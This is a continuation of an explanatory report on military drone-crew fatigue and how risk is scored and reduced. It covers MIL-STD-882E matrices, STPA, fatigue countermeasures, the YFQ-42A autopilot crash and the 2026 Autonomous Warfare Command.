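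The invented storm example behaves similarly. Resting every crew cuts the failures from 23 to 11 per 10,000 missions, while halving link losses in storms cuts them to 12, so rest comes out slightly ahead. If fatigue only doubles the chance of a wrong response in a storm, from 0.10 to 0.20, the example starts with 17 failures. Rest still leaves 11, but the better link leaves 9. The ranking reverses, but storms account for more than 90 per cent of the failures in both versions. An analyst can therefore trust a ranking that holds under any plausible change in the numbers, and should treat two close options as tied.

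Better estimates for drone crews would have to come largely from simulators and would require many trials. Suppose rested operators misdiagnose 1 per cent of simulated faults and tired ones 5 per cent, and researchers run 1,000 trials with each group. The rested group would make about 10 errors and the tired group about 50. Because the rested group would make so few errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the multiplier would run from roughly 2.5 to 10. Harder faults would produce more errors and a narrower interval, but the multiplier for hard faults might not apply to easy ones.

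Boring and Blackman write that their approach "does not guarantee valid HEP [human error probability] estimates" and recommend comparing results with operating history, other analyses and expert judgement. For a drone squadron, that would mean recording link losses that ended safely, along with the weather and the crew's recent sleep. Those records would replace several of the guesses in a network like the one above and give safety staff a more reliable probability to convert into a risk level.

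## How the military scores and reviews these hazards

A programme manager with an estimate of 23 failures per 10,000 missions still has to decide whether that rate is acceptable and who must approve the risk. US programmes follow the Department of Defense standard *System Safety* (2012), usually called MIL-STD-882E, which defines risk as a combination of the severity and likelihood of a mishap.

The Pentagon amended MIL-STD-882E in September 2023 as part of a plan to reduce harm to civilians. DeLuca and Vega (2024) reported in *MIL-STD-882E* that a technical group had found 62 gaps in the standard. A successor, MIL-STD-882F, would need approval from a Pentagon standards council. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists the amended version as current. The tables below come from the 2012 text.

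### From hazard to signature

Safety staff first write down how the programme will manage safety. They then list the hazards by reviewing past mishaps, the hardware, the software, the operator's interface and the conditions in which crews will use the system. For each hazard, they rate the severity and probability of the mishap it could cause.

A mishap is Catastrophic if it could kill someone, cause a permanent total disability, or cost at least $10 million. It is Critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability, hospitalize three or more people, or cost between $1 million and $10 million. It is Marginal if it could make someone miss work or cost at least $100,000, and Negligible if it meets none of these thresholds. Environmental damage can also raise the category.

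Staff read off the risk level from a matrix. The percentages are example bands from an appendix, which programmes don't have to use.

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (10% or more) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable (1% to 10%) | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional (0.1% to 1%) | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
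| Remote (one in a million to 0.1%) | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable (below one in a million) | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A sixth level, Eliminated, is for hazards that can no longer occur.

Staff then look for ways to reduce the risk. They first try to design the hazard out. If they can't, they try to make a mishap less likely or less severe through design, then add safety devices, then warnings, and finally procedures and training. The Department of Defense advises against relying only on procedures and training when a mishap could be Critical or Catastrophic. MIL-STD-882E gives little detail on which measures suit which level of risk, according to *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025), a paper on using a car-industry safety standard to help meet the military one.

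After the programme tests whether the measures work, an official must formally accept the remaining risk before people or equipment are exposed to it. Under Pentagon acquisition rules, the programme manager can accept Medium and Low risks, a programme executive officer accepts Serious ones, and the service's head of acquisition accepts High ones. A representative of the system's users must also agree to Serious and High risks. If later mishaps show that a risk is higher than first thought, an official must accept it again.

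### Scoring a lost drone

In the invented storm example, the analyst expected about 5 failures per 10,000 missions when ignoring the dependence between link losses and crew errors, and 23 when including it. Suppose each failure destroys a drone worth between $1 million and $10 million but hurts nobody, which makes it a Critical mishap. If the chance of losing the drone on one mission is p, the chance of losing it within n missions is

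1 − (1 − p)^n

For a drone that the service expects to fly ten missions, 5 per 10,000 becomes about 0.5 per cent, which is Occasional, so the risk is Serious. The higher figure becomes about 2.3 per cent, which is Probable, so the risk is High. An analyst who multiplied the two averages would send the decision to an official who is too junior.

The gap between the two ratings depends on how long the drone is supposed to last.

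| Expected missions | Ignoring dependence | Including dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05%, Medium | 0.2%, Serious |
| 3 | 0.16%, Serious | 0.7%, Serious |
| 10 | 0.5%, Serious | 2.3%, High |
| 30 | 1.6%, High | 6.7%, High |

The Department of Defense also lets programmes measure probability per flight hour, per year or per missile fired. Two offices could therefore give the same drone different ratings without either making a mistake. The programme must record which definition it used.

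Severity can matter more than the missing dependence. If the drone could kill someone on the ground, as the one near Nogales could have, the mishap is rated Catastrophic and the risk is High with either probability.

The standard's verbal definitions, which are the mandatory part, cause more trouble. For a single aircraft, "Occasional" means likely to happen sometime in its life, and "Probable" means will happen several times. Neither describes a 0.5 or 2.3 per cent chance of losing a drone, which can be lost only once. Someone using these definitions would probably choose "Remote", meaning unlikely but possible, and rate both risks as Medium.

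By contrast, the High rating at ten missions doesn't depend much on the exact effect of fatigue. Even if fatigue only doubles the chance of a wrong response in a storm, the lifetime chance is 1.7 per cent and the risk is still High.

### Rating software by what it controls

Analysts rate each software function by how much control it has, rather than by how likely it is to fail. The Department of Defense calls determining the probability of a software failure "difficult at best" and rules out basing it on historical data. Engineers can measure how fast hardware wears out, but a programming mistake may do nothing for years and then cause a failure every time a particular situation arises.

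| Category | What the software does | Possible drone example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, with no safe way for anyone to step in | Flight control after the link drops |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls it but leaves time for an independent safeguard, or shows a warning that needs an immediate response | Route-following under supervision |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | Issues commands that something or someone else must complete, with independent backups | Weapon release that needs approval |
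| 4. Influential | Informs decisions, but no operator action is needed to avoid a mishap | Maintenance forecasts |
| 5. No safety impact | Has no control over safety and provides no safety information | Formatting a mission log |

These labels differ from the Pentagon's categories of autonomous weapon, which depend on who selects the target, so a missile aimed entirely by a human can contain category 1 software. The Watchkeeper's stall protection, which accepted no commands during its emergency manoeuvres, would probably have been in category 1 if the US Army had rated it.

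Analysts combine the control category with the severity of a possible mishap to get a criticality index. At index 1, the programme must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. At index 2 it need not analyse the code, at index 3 it need not analyse the design either, and at index 4 it must only run safety tests. A programme that skips the work for index 1 must record the software's contribution to risk as High.

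The index shows how much checking the software needs, not how likely it is to fail, so analysts don't have to invent a failure rate. But the rating still depends on what they assume about the operator. An analyst who assumes an alert operator with a working link will put route-following in category 2. If the operator is asleep or the link is down, the same software has category 1 control. For a Critical mishap, the programme can skip analysing the code if the analyst makes the optimistic assumption. For a Catastrophic mishap, the assumption makes no difference because both categories lead to index 1.

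### The worksheet before a mission

A programme office cannot know how well a crew slept, so units assess the risk themselves before each mission, often with a worksheet that assigns points for crew rest, weather, experience and other factors. The total determines who may approve the flight. Forms vary, but a simple one might look like this, with invented scores.

| Item | 0 points | 2 points | 4 points |
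|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep in the past 24 hours | 8 hours or more | 6 to 8 hours | Under 6 hours |
| Weather | Clear | Rain or gusts | Storm |
| Experience | Both operators experienced | One new | Both new |

Suppose the mission commander can approve missions with total scores up to 4, the squadron commander can approve those with scores of 5 to 8, and anything higher goes to the next headquarters. An experienced but very tired crew in a storm scores 8, so the squadron commander can approve the mission. A slightly tired, completely inexperienced crew in light rain also scores 8.

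The form adds 4 points for short sleep in any weather, even though fatigue adds much more danger in a storm. In the storm example, a rested crew has about 1 failure per 10,000 missions in clear weather, and a tired crew has about 2.5. In storms, the rested crew has 200 and the tired crew has 600. Fatigue therefore adds 1.5 failures per 10,000 missions in clear weather and 400 in a storm.

Adding points can still work if each point represents a doubling of risk, because adding points then multiplies the risk. In the example, fatigue multiplies the clear-weather risk by 2.5 and a storm multiplies it by 200. Together they would give 500 failures per 10,000 missions, fairly close to the actual 600. But on that scale fatigue should score 1.3 points and a storm 7.6, not 4 each. A unit would need records of uneventful missions as well as accidents to work out such scores. A cruder solution is to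 send any mission with two top scores to a higher commander, whatever the total.

On the US Army's worksheet for deliberate risk assessment, staff rate each hazard separately rather than adding points, and the mission's overall rating must be at least as high as that of its worst hazard. A mission with one serious hazard therefore can't get a low rating just because its other hazards are minor. But if two Medium hazards are dangerous together, the mission can still be rated Medium unless somebody raises the rating.

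Any such form also depends on honest and accurate answers. Since reported hours of sleep did not correlate with fatigue in the Air Force surveys, a commander might learn more by asking when the crew slept and how many nights in a row they have worked.

### Reviews of autonomous weapons

People outside the programme also review weapons. The US services have boards that examine whether a weapon could arm, fire or explode when it should not. The Navy set up its board after the 1967 fire on the aircraft carrier USS Forrestal. Specialists from the services meet in the Joint Weapon Safety Working Group, according to *Communities and Working Groups*, a page from the Pentagon's research and engineering office. A Pentagon instruction on joint safety reviews of weapons and lasers established the group.

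The three senior officials who must approve most autonomous weapons consider questions that a board concerned with explosives might not, such as whether commanders can exercise enough judgement over the use of force. A weapon that never fires by accident could pass a safety board but fail this review if it fires at the wrong targets while working as designed.

Both reviews cover a weapon's design and the plans for using it, so reviewers can't tell whether the crew on a particular night will be fit to supervise it. If they approve the weapon because an operator can stop it, they are relying on the unit to provide enough staff and sleep years later.

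Britain relies more on a written argument called a safety case. The Ministry of Defence expects it to explain why a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions and to give evidence for each claim. This format should expose unsupported claims, but only if someone challenges claims such as the Watchkeeper designers' assumption about blocked airspeed probes.

### What a risk matrix hides

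A risk matrix can hide a real reduction in risk if the rating stays the same. In the storm example, resting every crew lowers the chance of losing the drone over ten missions from 2.3 to 1.1 per cent. Halving the link losses in storms instead lowers it to 1.2 per cent. The risk is still rated High in both cases, so a manager who looks only at the ratings would see no benefit from either measure. Doing both lowers the chance to 0.6 per cent and the rating to Serious.

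It can also put risks in the wrong order. A 0.9 per cent chance of losing a $9 million aircraft is an average loss of $81,000 and rates as Serious. A 1.1 per cent chance of losing a $1.1 million aircraft is an average loss of about $12,000 but rates as High.

The probability bands are uneven too. Frequent, Probable and Occasional are each separated by a factor of ten, whereas Remote runs from one in a thousand to one in a million. According to 2005 slides from NDIA, a US defence industry association, a committee chose the thresholds and made the larger jump because it had too few levels to continue in steps of ten. The one-in-a-million figure came from munitions work, where it seemed unapproachable.

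In their MIT master's thesis, *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, Gregorian and Yoo (2021) studied how people use the matrix in practice. Both were serving US military officers, and they had Army support. They interviewed 23 people involved in defence risk management, including safety engineers, programme managers and contractors. Some interviewees described filling in assessments as a formality, or preparing briefings to "make the boss happy". Organisations also used different scales and definitions, so a "low probability" in one office could mean something else in another.

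Interviewees reported that some probabilities for new equipment were guesses. Gregorian and Yoo cite the Boeing 787, whose reliability analysis predicted one battery failure in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries caught fire within the first 52,000 hours, nearly 400 times the predicted rate. Two fires are too few to establish the true rate, but they would be very unlikely if the prediction were correct.

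Estimates of human error, such as SPAR-H's multiplier for fatigue, are no more certain, and a risk matrix displays them as coloured squares that don't show the uncertainty.

Interviewees still valued the matrix because everybody understands it and it draws senior officials' attention to the worst risks. It can also start a discussion that is more useful than the score. The standard tells analysts to examine human interfaces, and warns that mishaps in software-heavy systems will probably involve hardware, software and human errors together. Gregorian and Yoo therefore go too far when they argue that the current matrix measures only reliability. Analysts can still find these combinations of errors when they use the matrix, but it doesn't help them do so.

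### STPA on one command

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding those combinations. It builds on the work of Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who supervised the thesis. In STPA, an accident is a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed.

The analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them, then diagrams who or what controls what, with arrows for commands and feedback. The analyst then asks how each command could be unsafe, and finally what could cause that.

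For example, an operator supervising an air-defence weapon might be able to order it to hold fire until further notice. An analyst using STPA would consider four ways this command could be unsafe.

| Type of unsafe command | Example |
|---|---|
| The operator does not give it | The weapon is engaging a friendly aircraft and nobody orders it to hold fire |
| The operator gives it when it is dangerous | The operator orders it to hold fire as a real missile approaches |
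| The timing or order is wrong | The order comes after the interceptor has launched |
| It lasts too long or not long enough | The operator lifts the hold while the friendly aircraft is still in range |

The analyst then looks for the causes of each. In the first case, the operator may get misleading feedback, such as a missile symbol on what is really an aircraft, or a frozen picture that looks live. The feedback may also be correct while the operator wrongly believes that the weapon is in manual mode and waiting for approval, or that a colleague has already given the order. The operator may also be asleep or too slow to react.

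In another case, the operator orders the weapon to hold fire, but the link is down or the weapon's software rejects the command. The analyst lists this failure separately because better training or more sleep would not prevent it.

A storm could appear several times in this list because it might freeze the picture, prolong the operator's shift and cut the link. An analyst has a good chance of noticing this when writing out the causes side by side, but might miss it when multiplying three separate probabilities. STPA does not calculate how much more likely the storm makes an accident, though.

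The analyst turns the findings into requirements, such as that the weapon must hold fire whenever it loses its link. As the second row of the table shows, that requirement could leave a base or boat defenceless against a real missile. STPA exposes this conflict before anyone builds the weapon, but people still have to decide which danger to accept.

The second Patriot shootdown involved a command of this kind. The order "Bring your launchers to ready" was safe when the batteries were in manual mode but unsafe in automatic mode. An analyst who asked the four questions about that order might have caught this, although it is easier to see in hindsight.

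Gregorian and Yoo applied STPA to a hypothetical military helicopter that could fly with or without a crew. They examined only the exchange between the operator and the aircraft's software, but still found 67 scenarios that could lead to a loss. In one, an operator busy with mission tasks misses an alert while the aircraft drifts towards another helicopter in its formation. In another, dust covers the altitude indicator and the operator sets too little power for landing.

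### A related method for human-machine teams

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose another method with a similar purpose. They draw the human's and the machine's decision cycles side by side, each going from observing to acting, and mark every point where one passes something to the other. At each point, they ask a standard set of questions about the machine's output, including how accurate it is, whether a small change in the input alters it greatly, whether it shows its uncertainty, and how unfamiliar data affects it. They also ask whether the person is using the output as its designer intended.

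Larwood and colleagues use the example of a fictional AI assistant that recommends landing sequences to an air traffic controller. The example was inspired by a 2023 incident in which a controller with a heavy workload missed an earlier chance to land an aircraft with a fuel emergency. If the controller can't understand the assistant's recommendation in time, the controller might start ignoring the assistant or accept its advice without understanding it. Larwood and colleagues find two possible causes of this problem, unfamiliar data and small changes in the input that keep reordering the sequence.

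A drone crew could face the same problem if its software proposed a new route every few seconds as a storm moved. Designers using the method would ask whether a tired crew would follow the changing advice or stop reading it, which are opposite errors with different remedies. But the example is invented, and the paper includes no experiment. Larwood and colleagues also offer no fixed procedure for tracing a failure's effects or any way to rank the risks they find.

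### Can these methods rank risks?

A programme manager with a limited budget cannot tell from a list of 67 scenarios which to fix first, and a full analysis of an aircraft would produce many more. This is a serious weakness of STPA as a replacement for the matrix. Gregorian and Yoo try to remove it by ranking scenarios by how well designers can control them.

A design change that makes the scenario less likely earns 3 points, a system that detects the scenario and prompts a response earns 2, and training or procedures earn 1. Each type counts only once, so two design changes still earn 3 points and the maximum is 6. The total replaces probability on the matrix, with 0 in place of Frequent and 6 in place of Improbable. Scenarios that designers can rule out count as Eliminated.

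In one scenario, the operator misunderstands the state of the flight controls. Gregorian and Yoo propose an alert, an emergency system that acts if the operator does not, and better training. The alert and emergency system are both detection measures, so together they earn 2 points, and training adds 1. The total of 3 corresponds to a probability of Occasional. They rate the remaining severity under each measure alone and average the ratings, which gives Marginal. On the standard matrix, this combination is a Medium risk.

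This score lets managers rank scenarios without making up a failure rate, and design changes earn more credit than reminders to be careful. But if designers have the same measures against two scenarios, both get the same score, even if one could arise on every flight and the other might arise once in ten years. A manager who used only this score could spend the budget on the rare one.

The points also don't account for dependence between measures. An alarm that needs a human response, combined with training, earns 3 points, the same as a design change, although both the alarm and the training fail if the operator is asleep. Averaging severity can also make an aircraft look more dangerous when a precaution is added. If one measure would reduce a mishap to Negligible and the programme adds a weaker one that would only reduce it to Critical, the average worsens to Marginal.

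Under the military standard, a score of Eliminated means that the mishap cannot happen. Gregorian and Yoo gave this score to 30 of the 67 scenarios, assuming that the programme adopts every measure. In one of these, enemy fire or illness incapacitates the operator. The measures for it are a system that monitors the operator, an autopilot that can take over, and remote control. They make a crash less likely, but it is still possible because the shot that hits the operator could also damage the autopilot or the antenna.

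The researchers acknowledge that people could manipulate the scores, and recommend that whoever proposes a safety measure should not also judge how much it reduces severity. They did not compare their ranking with a conventional assessment of the same aircraft. A fair test would have two teams assess the same new drone, one using STPA and the other using the usual methods, and later check which team's list had included the failures that occurred and ranked them near the top.

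## Which measures lower the risk

The usual measures for lowering risk act at different steps of the control loop, and researchers have tested few of them on drone crews.

| Measure | Where it acts | Where the evidence comes from | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| More crews | The operator's alertness | Predator crews, by survey and schedule model | Staff and training |
| Naps | The operator's alertness | Sleep research on other groups | Cover during the nap |
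| Stimulants | The operator's alertness | Military pilots and other aircrew | Side effects, worse sleep afterwards |
| Alertness tests | Who starts a shift | Air-ambulance staff | Lost shifts |
| Clearer alarms | Diagnosis of a fault | Drone accident investigations | Redesign and retraining |
| Overlapping handovers | The incoming operator's picture | Air traffic controllers | Paid overlap |
| Backup links | Commands and feedback | Engineering calculation, failures in drone tests | Equipment, weight and power |
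| Weather limits | The link, the vehicle and the length of the shift | Drone accident inquiries | Cancelled missions |

### More crews

A drone can stay in the air while a fresh crew takes over on the ground, but only if the unit has enough crews. The Pentagon's drone planners had such handovers in mind in 2005 when they wrote that "crew duty periods are now irrelevant to aircraft endurance". Tvaryanas and colleagues found that the Predator squadron at Nellis had 6.8 crews for each control station in 2006, when Air Combat Command required 12.

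A station that runs day and night on three shifts needs three crews a day. Each crew flies on 25 per cent of days if the station has 12 crews, and on 44 per cent if it has 6.8. Leave, illness, training and office work have to fit into the remaining days.

The shortage also ruled out better rosters. Night workers do best with a single night shift followed by 24 hours off, but the squadron's crews worked up to six nights in a row. Tvaryanas and colleagues looked for a schedule with more days off and found none the squadron could staff. They concluded that the root problem was too few people, not the schedule, which fits the unchanged fatigue scores. But they had no fully staffed drone squadron for comparison, so they could not measure how much extra crews would help.

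If a crew is one pilot and one sensor operator, increasing a station's staffing from 6.8 crews to 12 takes about ten more people. A squadron could also limit how long anyone stays on shift work. In the survey, the odds of excessive sleepiness were about 10 per cent higher for each additional month of shift work, or roughly three times as high after a year. That yearly estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval running from a slight increase to more than ninefold. Because the survey was taken at one point in time, it also can't show that longer shift work caused the sleepiness.

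Tvaryanas and colleagues also recommended bright light in the control station at night, carpools, and somewhere to nap before driving home. Of the 66 people they surveyed, 52 rarely or never took such a nap. These steps cost much less than adding crews, but the study did not test them.

Limits on duty hours are cheaper still, although commanders can override them when a mission requires it. *Fatigue in Aviation* (Wingelaar-Jagt et al., 2021) cites a US accident-board study in which flight crews awake for more than 13 hours made 40 per cent more errors than crews awake for about five. A limit on flying hours does not count the hours awake before the shift.

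### Naps and stimulants

The two-process model gives a rough estimate of how much a nap helps. In the earlier example, the operator who got up at 11 a.m. and was still working at 5 a.m. had a score of 0.80. A nap from 8 p.m. to 9:30 p.m. would lower that score to about 0.68. The model leaves out the grogginess that follows waking, so an operator who naps during a shift should wait before taking control.

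The timing of a nap also matters. Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues write that people find it very difficult to fall asleep in the last couple of hours before their usual bedtime, whereas their alertness dips between 2 and 4 p.m. An operator who normally sleeps at night may therefore lie awake if the squadron schedules the nap just before a night shift.

*Efficacy of Fatigue Countermeasures on Cognitive Performance and Operational Safety* (Alzahrani, Alessa and colleagues, 2025) reviews seven studies of military pilots and aircrew since 2014, none of which tested naps. In the Predator survey, people who napped on duty were more likely to be excessively sleepy, but Tvaryanas and colleagues reasonably took this as a sign that tired people nap, not that naps do harm.

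Caffeine has fairly good support. In a placebo-controlled trial that Alzahrani and colleagues review, 30 people in military aviation stayed awake into the night, and a single 300-milligram dose, about three cups of coffee, reduced the decline in their performance. People who regularly consumed a lot of caffeine benefited as much as the others. This counts against Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues' suggestion that high daily consumption might explain why many aircrew found caffeine supplements useless.

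The evidence on modafinil, a prescription drug that promotes wakefulness, is mixed. Dutch fighter pilots reported benefits on 95 per cent of 192 flights, but they knew they had taken it, and there was no comparison group. In a controlled trial with 32 aircrew, modafinil and caffeine both shortened reaction times, and modafinil also reduced lapses. The people most vulnerable to sleep loss benefited most. In another trial, 12 pilots flew a simulator while staying awake for 27 hours, and modafinil did not significantly improve how well they held altitude, speed or heading.

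Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that drugs have the strongest evidence of any countermeasure for acute fatigue in military pilots, but five of their seven studies tested drugs, so their conclusion partly reflects what researchers chose to study. None of the trials tested drone crews or fatigue caused by monotony. A stimulant is more useful to a fighter pilot over the sea, who has no replacement, than to an operator in a control station where someone else could take over. Caffeine late in a night shift can also disrupt the next day's sleep and leave the operator more tired the following night.

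### Checking whether the operator is fit

People judge their own sleepiness poorly, so a squadron might test for it. In *Use of the psychomotor vigilance test* (2023), Mollicone, Kan and colleagues had 1,061 staff of an American air-ambulance company take a three-minute reaction test before, during and after shifts. Staff failed if they made twelve or more errors, counting slow and premature responses. They failed 2.1 per cent of the 95,493 valid tests.

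Staff in the company's control centre, whose desk work most resembles a drone crew's, failed 4.2 per cent of the time, compared with 0.8 per cent for pilots. The two groups also worked different shifts, so the desk work may not explain the difference.

Staff who had slept less than four hours failed the test three times as often as those who had slept seven to nine. But they accounted for only 43 of the 1,133 failures at the start of a shift, and people who reported seven hours or more accounted for 468. The test may have caught tired people who would be missed by only asking about sleep, though distraction or illness could also have caused some of these failures. Mollicone and colleagues did not check whether people who failed later made more mistakes at work, or whether testing reduced accidents. Five of the nine researchers worked for the company that makes the test.

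A drone station with three two-person crews a day would run six tests a day, one for each person at the start of a shift. At the control-centre rate, somebody would fail about every four days. A squadron as short of people as the one at Nellis might have no replacement, and the commander would then have to cancel the flight or ignore the result. A short test at the start of a shift also can't show how alert someone will be after five hours of watching a road.

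Eye tracking could monitor the operator throughout the shift. Alzahrani and colleagues describe a workload study in which the pupil size of 14 Indian Air Force pilots distinguished between flying conditions in a simulator but not in a real aircraft, where the light kept changing. Drone control stations have steadier light, so the method might work better there. But the bright lighting that Tvaryanas and colleagues recommend for night shifts would shrink the pupils and could mask the changes being measured.

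### Alarms and handovers

A clearer alarm can help an operator who is already tired, though the evidence for this comes from accident investigations, not trials. At Nogales, every fault set off the same tone. The crew would have had less to diagnose if the alarm had named the fault and ranked it by urgency.

Cutting the number of alarms is riskier. Suppressing every caution that lasts less than 20 seconds, for example, might keep crews from learning to wait for warnings to clear, but it would have hidden the 14-second airspeed caution on the Watchkeeper lost in February 2017. That was the only warning early enough for the crew to fly the aircraft back. A better rule might keep short cautions but mark those that require a landing even after they clear.

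The evidence on handovers comes from air traffic control, where working in parallel with the outgoing controller roughly halved the incoming controller's early drop in performance. At a station that runs around the clock, a 15-minute overlap at each of three shift changes takes 45 minutes a day, or about 3 per cent of a crew's time. Crews could use the overlap to go through the current mode, fuel, recurring warnings and the lost-link plan. Even this overlap is harder to staff with fewer crews.

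### Backup links and weather limits

A backup link helps only when it works while the main link is down. In the invented storm example, the main link fails on 1.475 per cent of missions. If two such links failed independently, both would fail on about 2 in 10,000 missions (1.475 per cent squared). But each link fails on 20 per cent of stormy missions, so both fail on about 20 in 10,000, even if the weather is the only thing they have in common.

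Weather limits reduce both lost links and prolonged shifts by cancelling missions in bad weather, which is their common cause. Suppose forecasts let the squadron cancel four-fifths of its stormy missions but also lead it to cancel 5 per cent of the clear ones. The table compares these measures.

| Measure in the storm example | Link losses with a wrong response, per 10,000 planned missions |
|---|---|
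| None | 23 |
| Every crew rested | 11 |
| Second link, equally vulnerable to storms | 4 |
| Same second link, but a quarter of main-link failures also disable it | 9 |
| Cancelling when forecasters expect a storm | 6 |

The fourth row could represent two terminals on one satellite network or two transmitters on one generator. It has roughly twice as many failures as the third row, so a programme should check what a second link would share with the first before paying for it.

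The weather limit means cancelling 875 missions, about 50 for each failure avoided. That may be acceptable in training but not when troops on the ground need the drone. A limit has to cover the weather at the ground antenna as well as along the drone's route.

### The case for autonomy as a remedy

Software does not get sleepy or bored, so its monitoring does not get worse over a long shift. Fatigue contributed to about 4 per cent of all US Air Force mishaps over nearly 15 years and 24 per cent of the most serious, according to research that Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues cite. The share may be higher for serious mishaps only because investigators looked harder for fatigue in those cases. Still, these figures suggest that a system requiring less human vigilance could prevent some serious accidents.

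The automated landing system on the Army's Shadow already avoids the kind of error that pilots made when landing the Hunter by hand. Supporters of autonomy can also argue that it would help when a drone loses its link to the operator. The drone could measure the wind, recalculate its fuel and divert to a nearer airfield without instructions, or avoid a storm that had formed since take-off. These navigation improvements don't require the drone to choose targets, which US policy treats separately.

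### The case against

Critics reply that automation takes over the easy part of the job and leaves people the hard part. Suppose an operator works 200 shifts a year and has to intervene in one of every 50, or four times a year. If better software reduces this to one in 1,000, the operator intervenes once every five years, after long periods with nothing to do. The monotony experiment and the Watchkeeper crashes give reason to expect that the operator will then respond poorly.

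Automation can reduce the number of failed interventions even if operators get out of practice and respond less well. A practised operator who intervenes 20 times in 1,000 shifts and gets 10 per cent of interventions wrong will fail twice. If automation cuts interventions to one per 1,000 shifts, an unpractised operator who gets half of them wrong will average 0.5 failures over the same period. An error rate of 10 per cent can rise at most tenfold, so automation that cuts interventions by more than a factor of ten will reduce these failures however out of practice the operator becomes.

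The critics' case is stronger where automation adds failures of its own. Resting or training the crew will not remove a programmer's mistake, which may do more harm than a tired operator's slip if it affects a whole fleet on the same day or if the system can fire weapons. Counting the human errors that autonomy removes is therefore not enough to show that it lowers the total risk, which also depends on how many new failures it adds and how severe they are.

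### The YFQ-42A crash

The YFQ-42A is a collaborative combat aircraft, an uncrewed jet meant to fly alongside a crewed fighter and take direction from its pilot. On 6 April 2026, one crashed shortly after take-off from its manufacturer's airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, and the aircraft was a total loss. According to General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026), a joint review with the Air Force traced the crash to an "autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft".

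An autopilot needs these figures to calculate how far to move the control surfaces. If it treats an aircraft as more nose-heavy than it is, for example, it may raise the nose too far on take-off, causing the aircraft to lose speed close to the ground. General Atomics did not say which way the error went, whether the fault lay in the software or in data someone had loaded, or whether an operator had time to act.

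In Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, the company's president said the autopilot was a new high-performance design for this prototype. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* explains that the autopilot is separate from the "AI pilot", the mission software that turns a human's broad directions into manoeuvres. The crash therefore provides little evidence about whether AI can make good tactical decisions.

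The crash supports the critics' point that automation moves errors into design. The reported cause was in the automation, and a better-rested operator would not have corrected the calculation. But this was one crash of a prototype, and a crewed jet with a new flight-control system could have had a similar fault. The crash cannot be used to compare the accident rates of autonomous and remotely flown aircraft.

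Supporters can also point to the aftermath, in which engineers corrected the software and flights resumed on 20 May (Defense One, 2026). One correction can go to every aircraft of the type, whereas fatigue has to be relieved crew by crew. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme for the Air Force, called the process "failing forward" and defended taking such risks in testing instead of in operations. That is sensible as long as testing exposes the faults that operations would. Testers can look for loading errors fairly easily on a range, but it is much harder to reproduce a tired pilot misunderstanding several drones in combat.

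The programme has moved quickly since the crash. General Atomics and Anduril received the first production contracts about ten weeks later (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). By 1 December a YFQ-42A had fired an air-to-air missile at a digital target (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*).

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

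On 30 September 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth announced a command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the US armed forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command will be led by a four-star officer, needs legislation from Congress, and has a target date of 1 October 2027. Hegseth also promised new occupational specialties in each military department to give "autonomous warfighters" a career path.

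A 30 November memo set 4 December as the date for directing the services on robotics career fields, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Each service will also set up a component command, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports. Separately, the Air Force intends to have 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032, according to *Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* (Stassis, 2026).

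Neither Hegseth's announcement, as Vincent reports it, nor the memo gives the number of crews or the number of vehicles per operator. Any conclusion about how the command will affect fatigue is therefore an inference, and the plans give reasons to expect both less fatigue and more.

Dedicated career fields could ease the shortage that Tvaryanas and colleagues blamed, because a service that recruits and promotes people as drone operators should find it easier to keep them. But some of the new posts may be for other work. The Army is creating "robotics technicians", and the Special Forces' training chief says battlefield autonomy demands more than drone pilots and mechanics (Tucker, 2026, *The real job of the Army's new 'robotics technicians' is constant adaptation*).

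The memo's emphasis on "scalable, cost-effective" systems discourages adding crews, since people are expensive. To keep 100 drones in the air around the clock, with one drone per station and 12 crews per station, a service would need 1,200 crews. If each crew supervised four drones, it would need only 25 stations and 300 crews. If the Pentagon buys drones faster than it trains operators, it will be tempted to settle for 300. That is dangerous because, as the fan-out calculation shows, waiting times rise steeply when a tired operator takes longer over each vehicle. The service could instead train 450 crews, or 18 per station, and so use part of the saving to give crews more rest.

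Jets like the YFQ-42A raise a different staffing problem because their supervisor is a fighter pilot who is already flying an aircraft. Adding jets need not require more operators, but each pilot would have more to watch and can't hand over to a fresh crew mid-flight.

Even a generous staffing rule would need enforcing. In 2006, Air Combat Command required 12 crews per station, but the squadron at Nellis was flying combat missions with little more than half that number.
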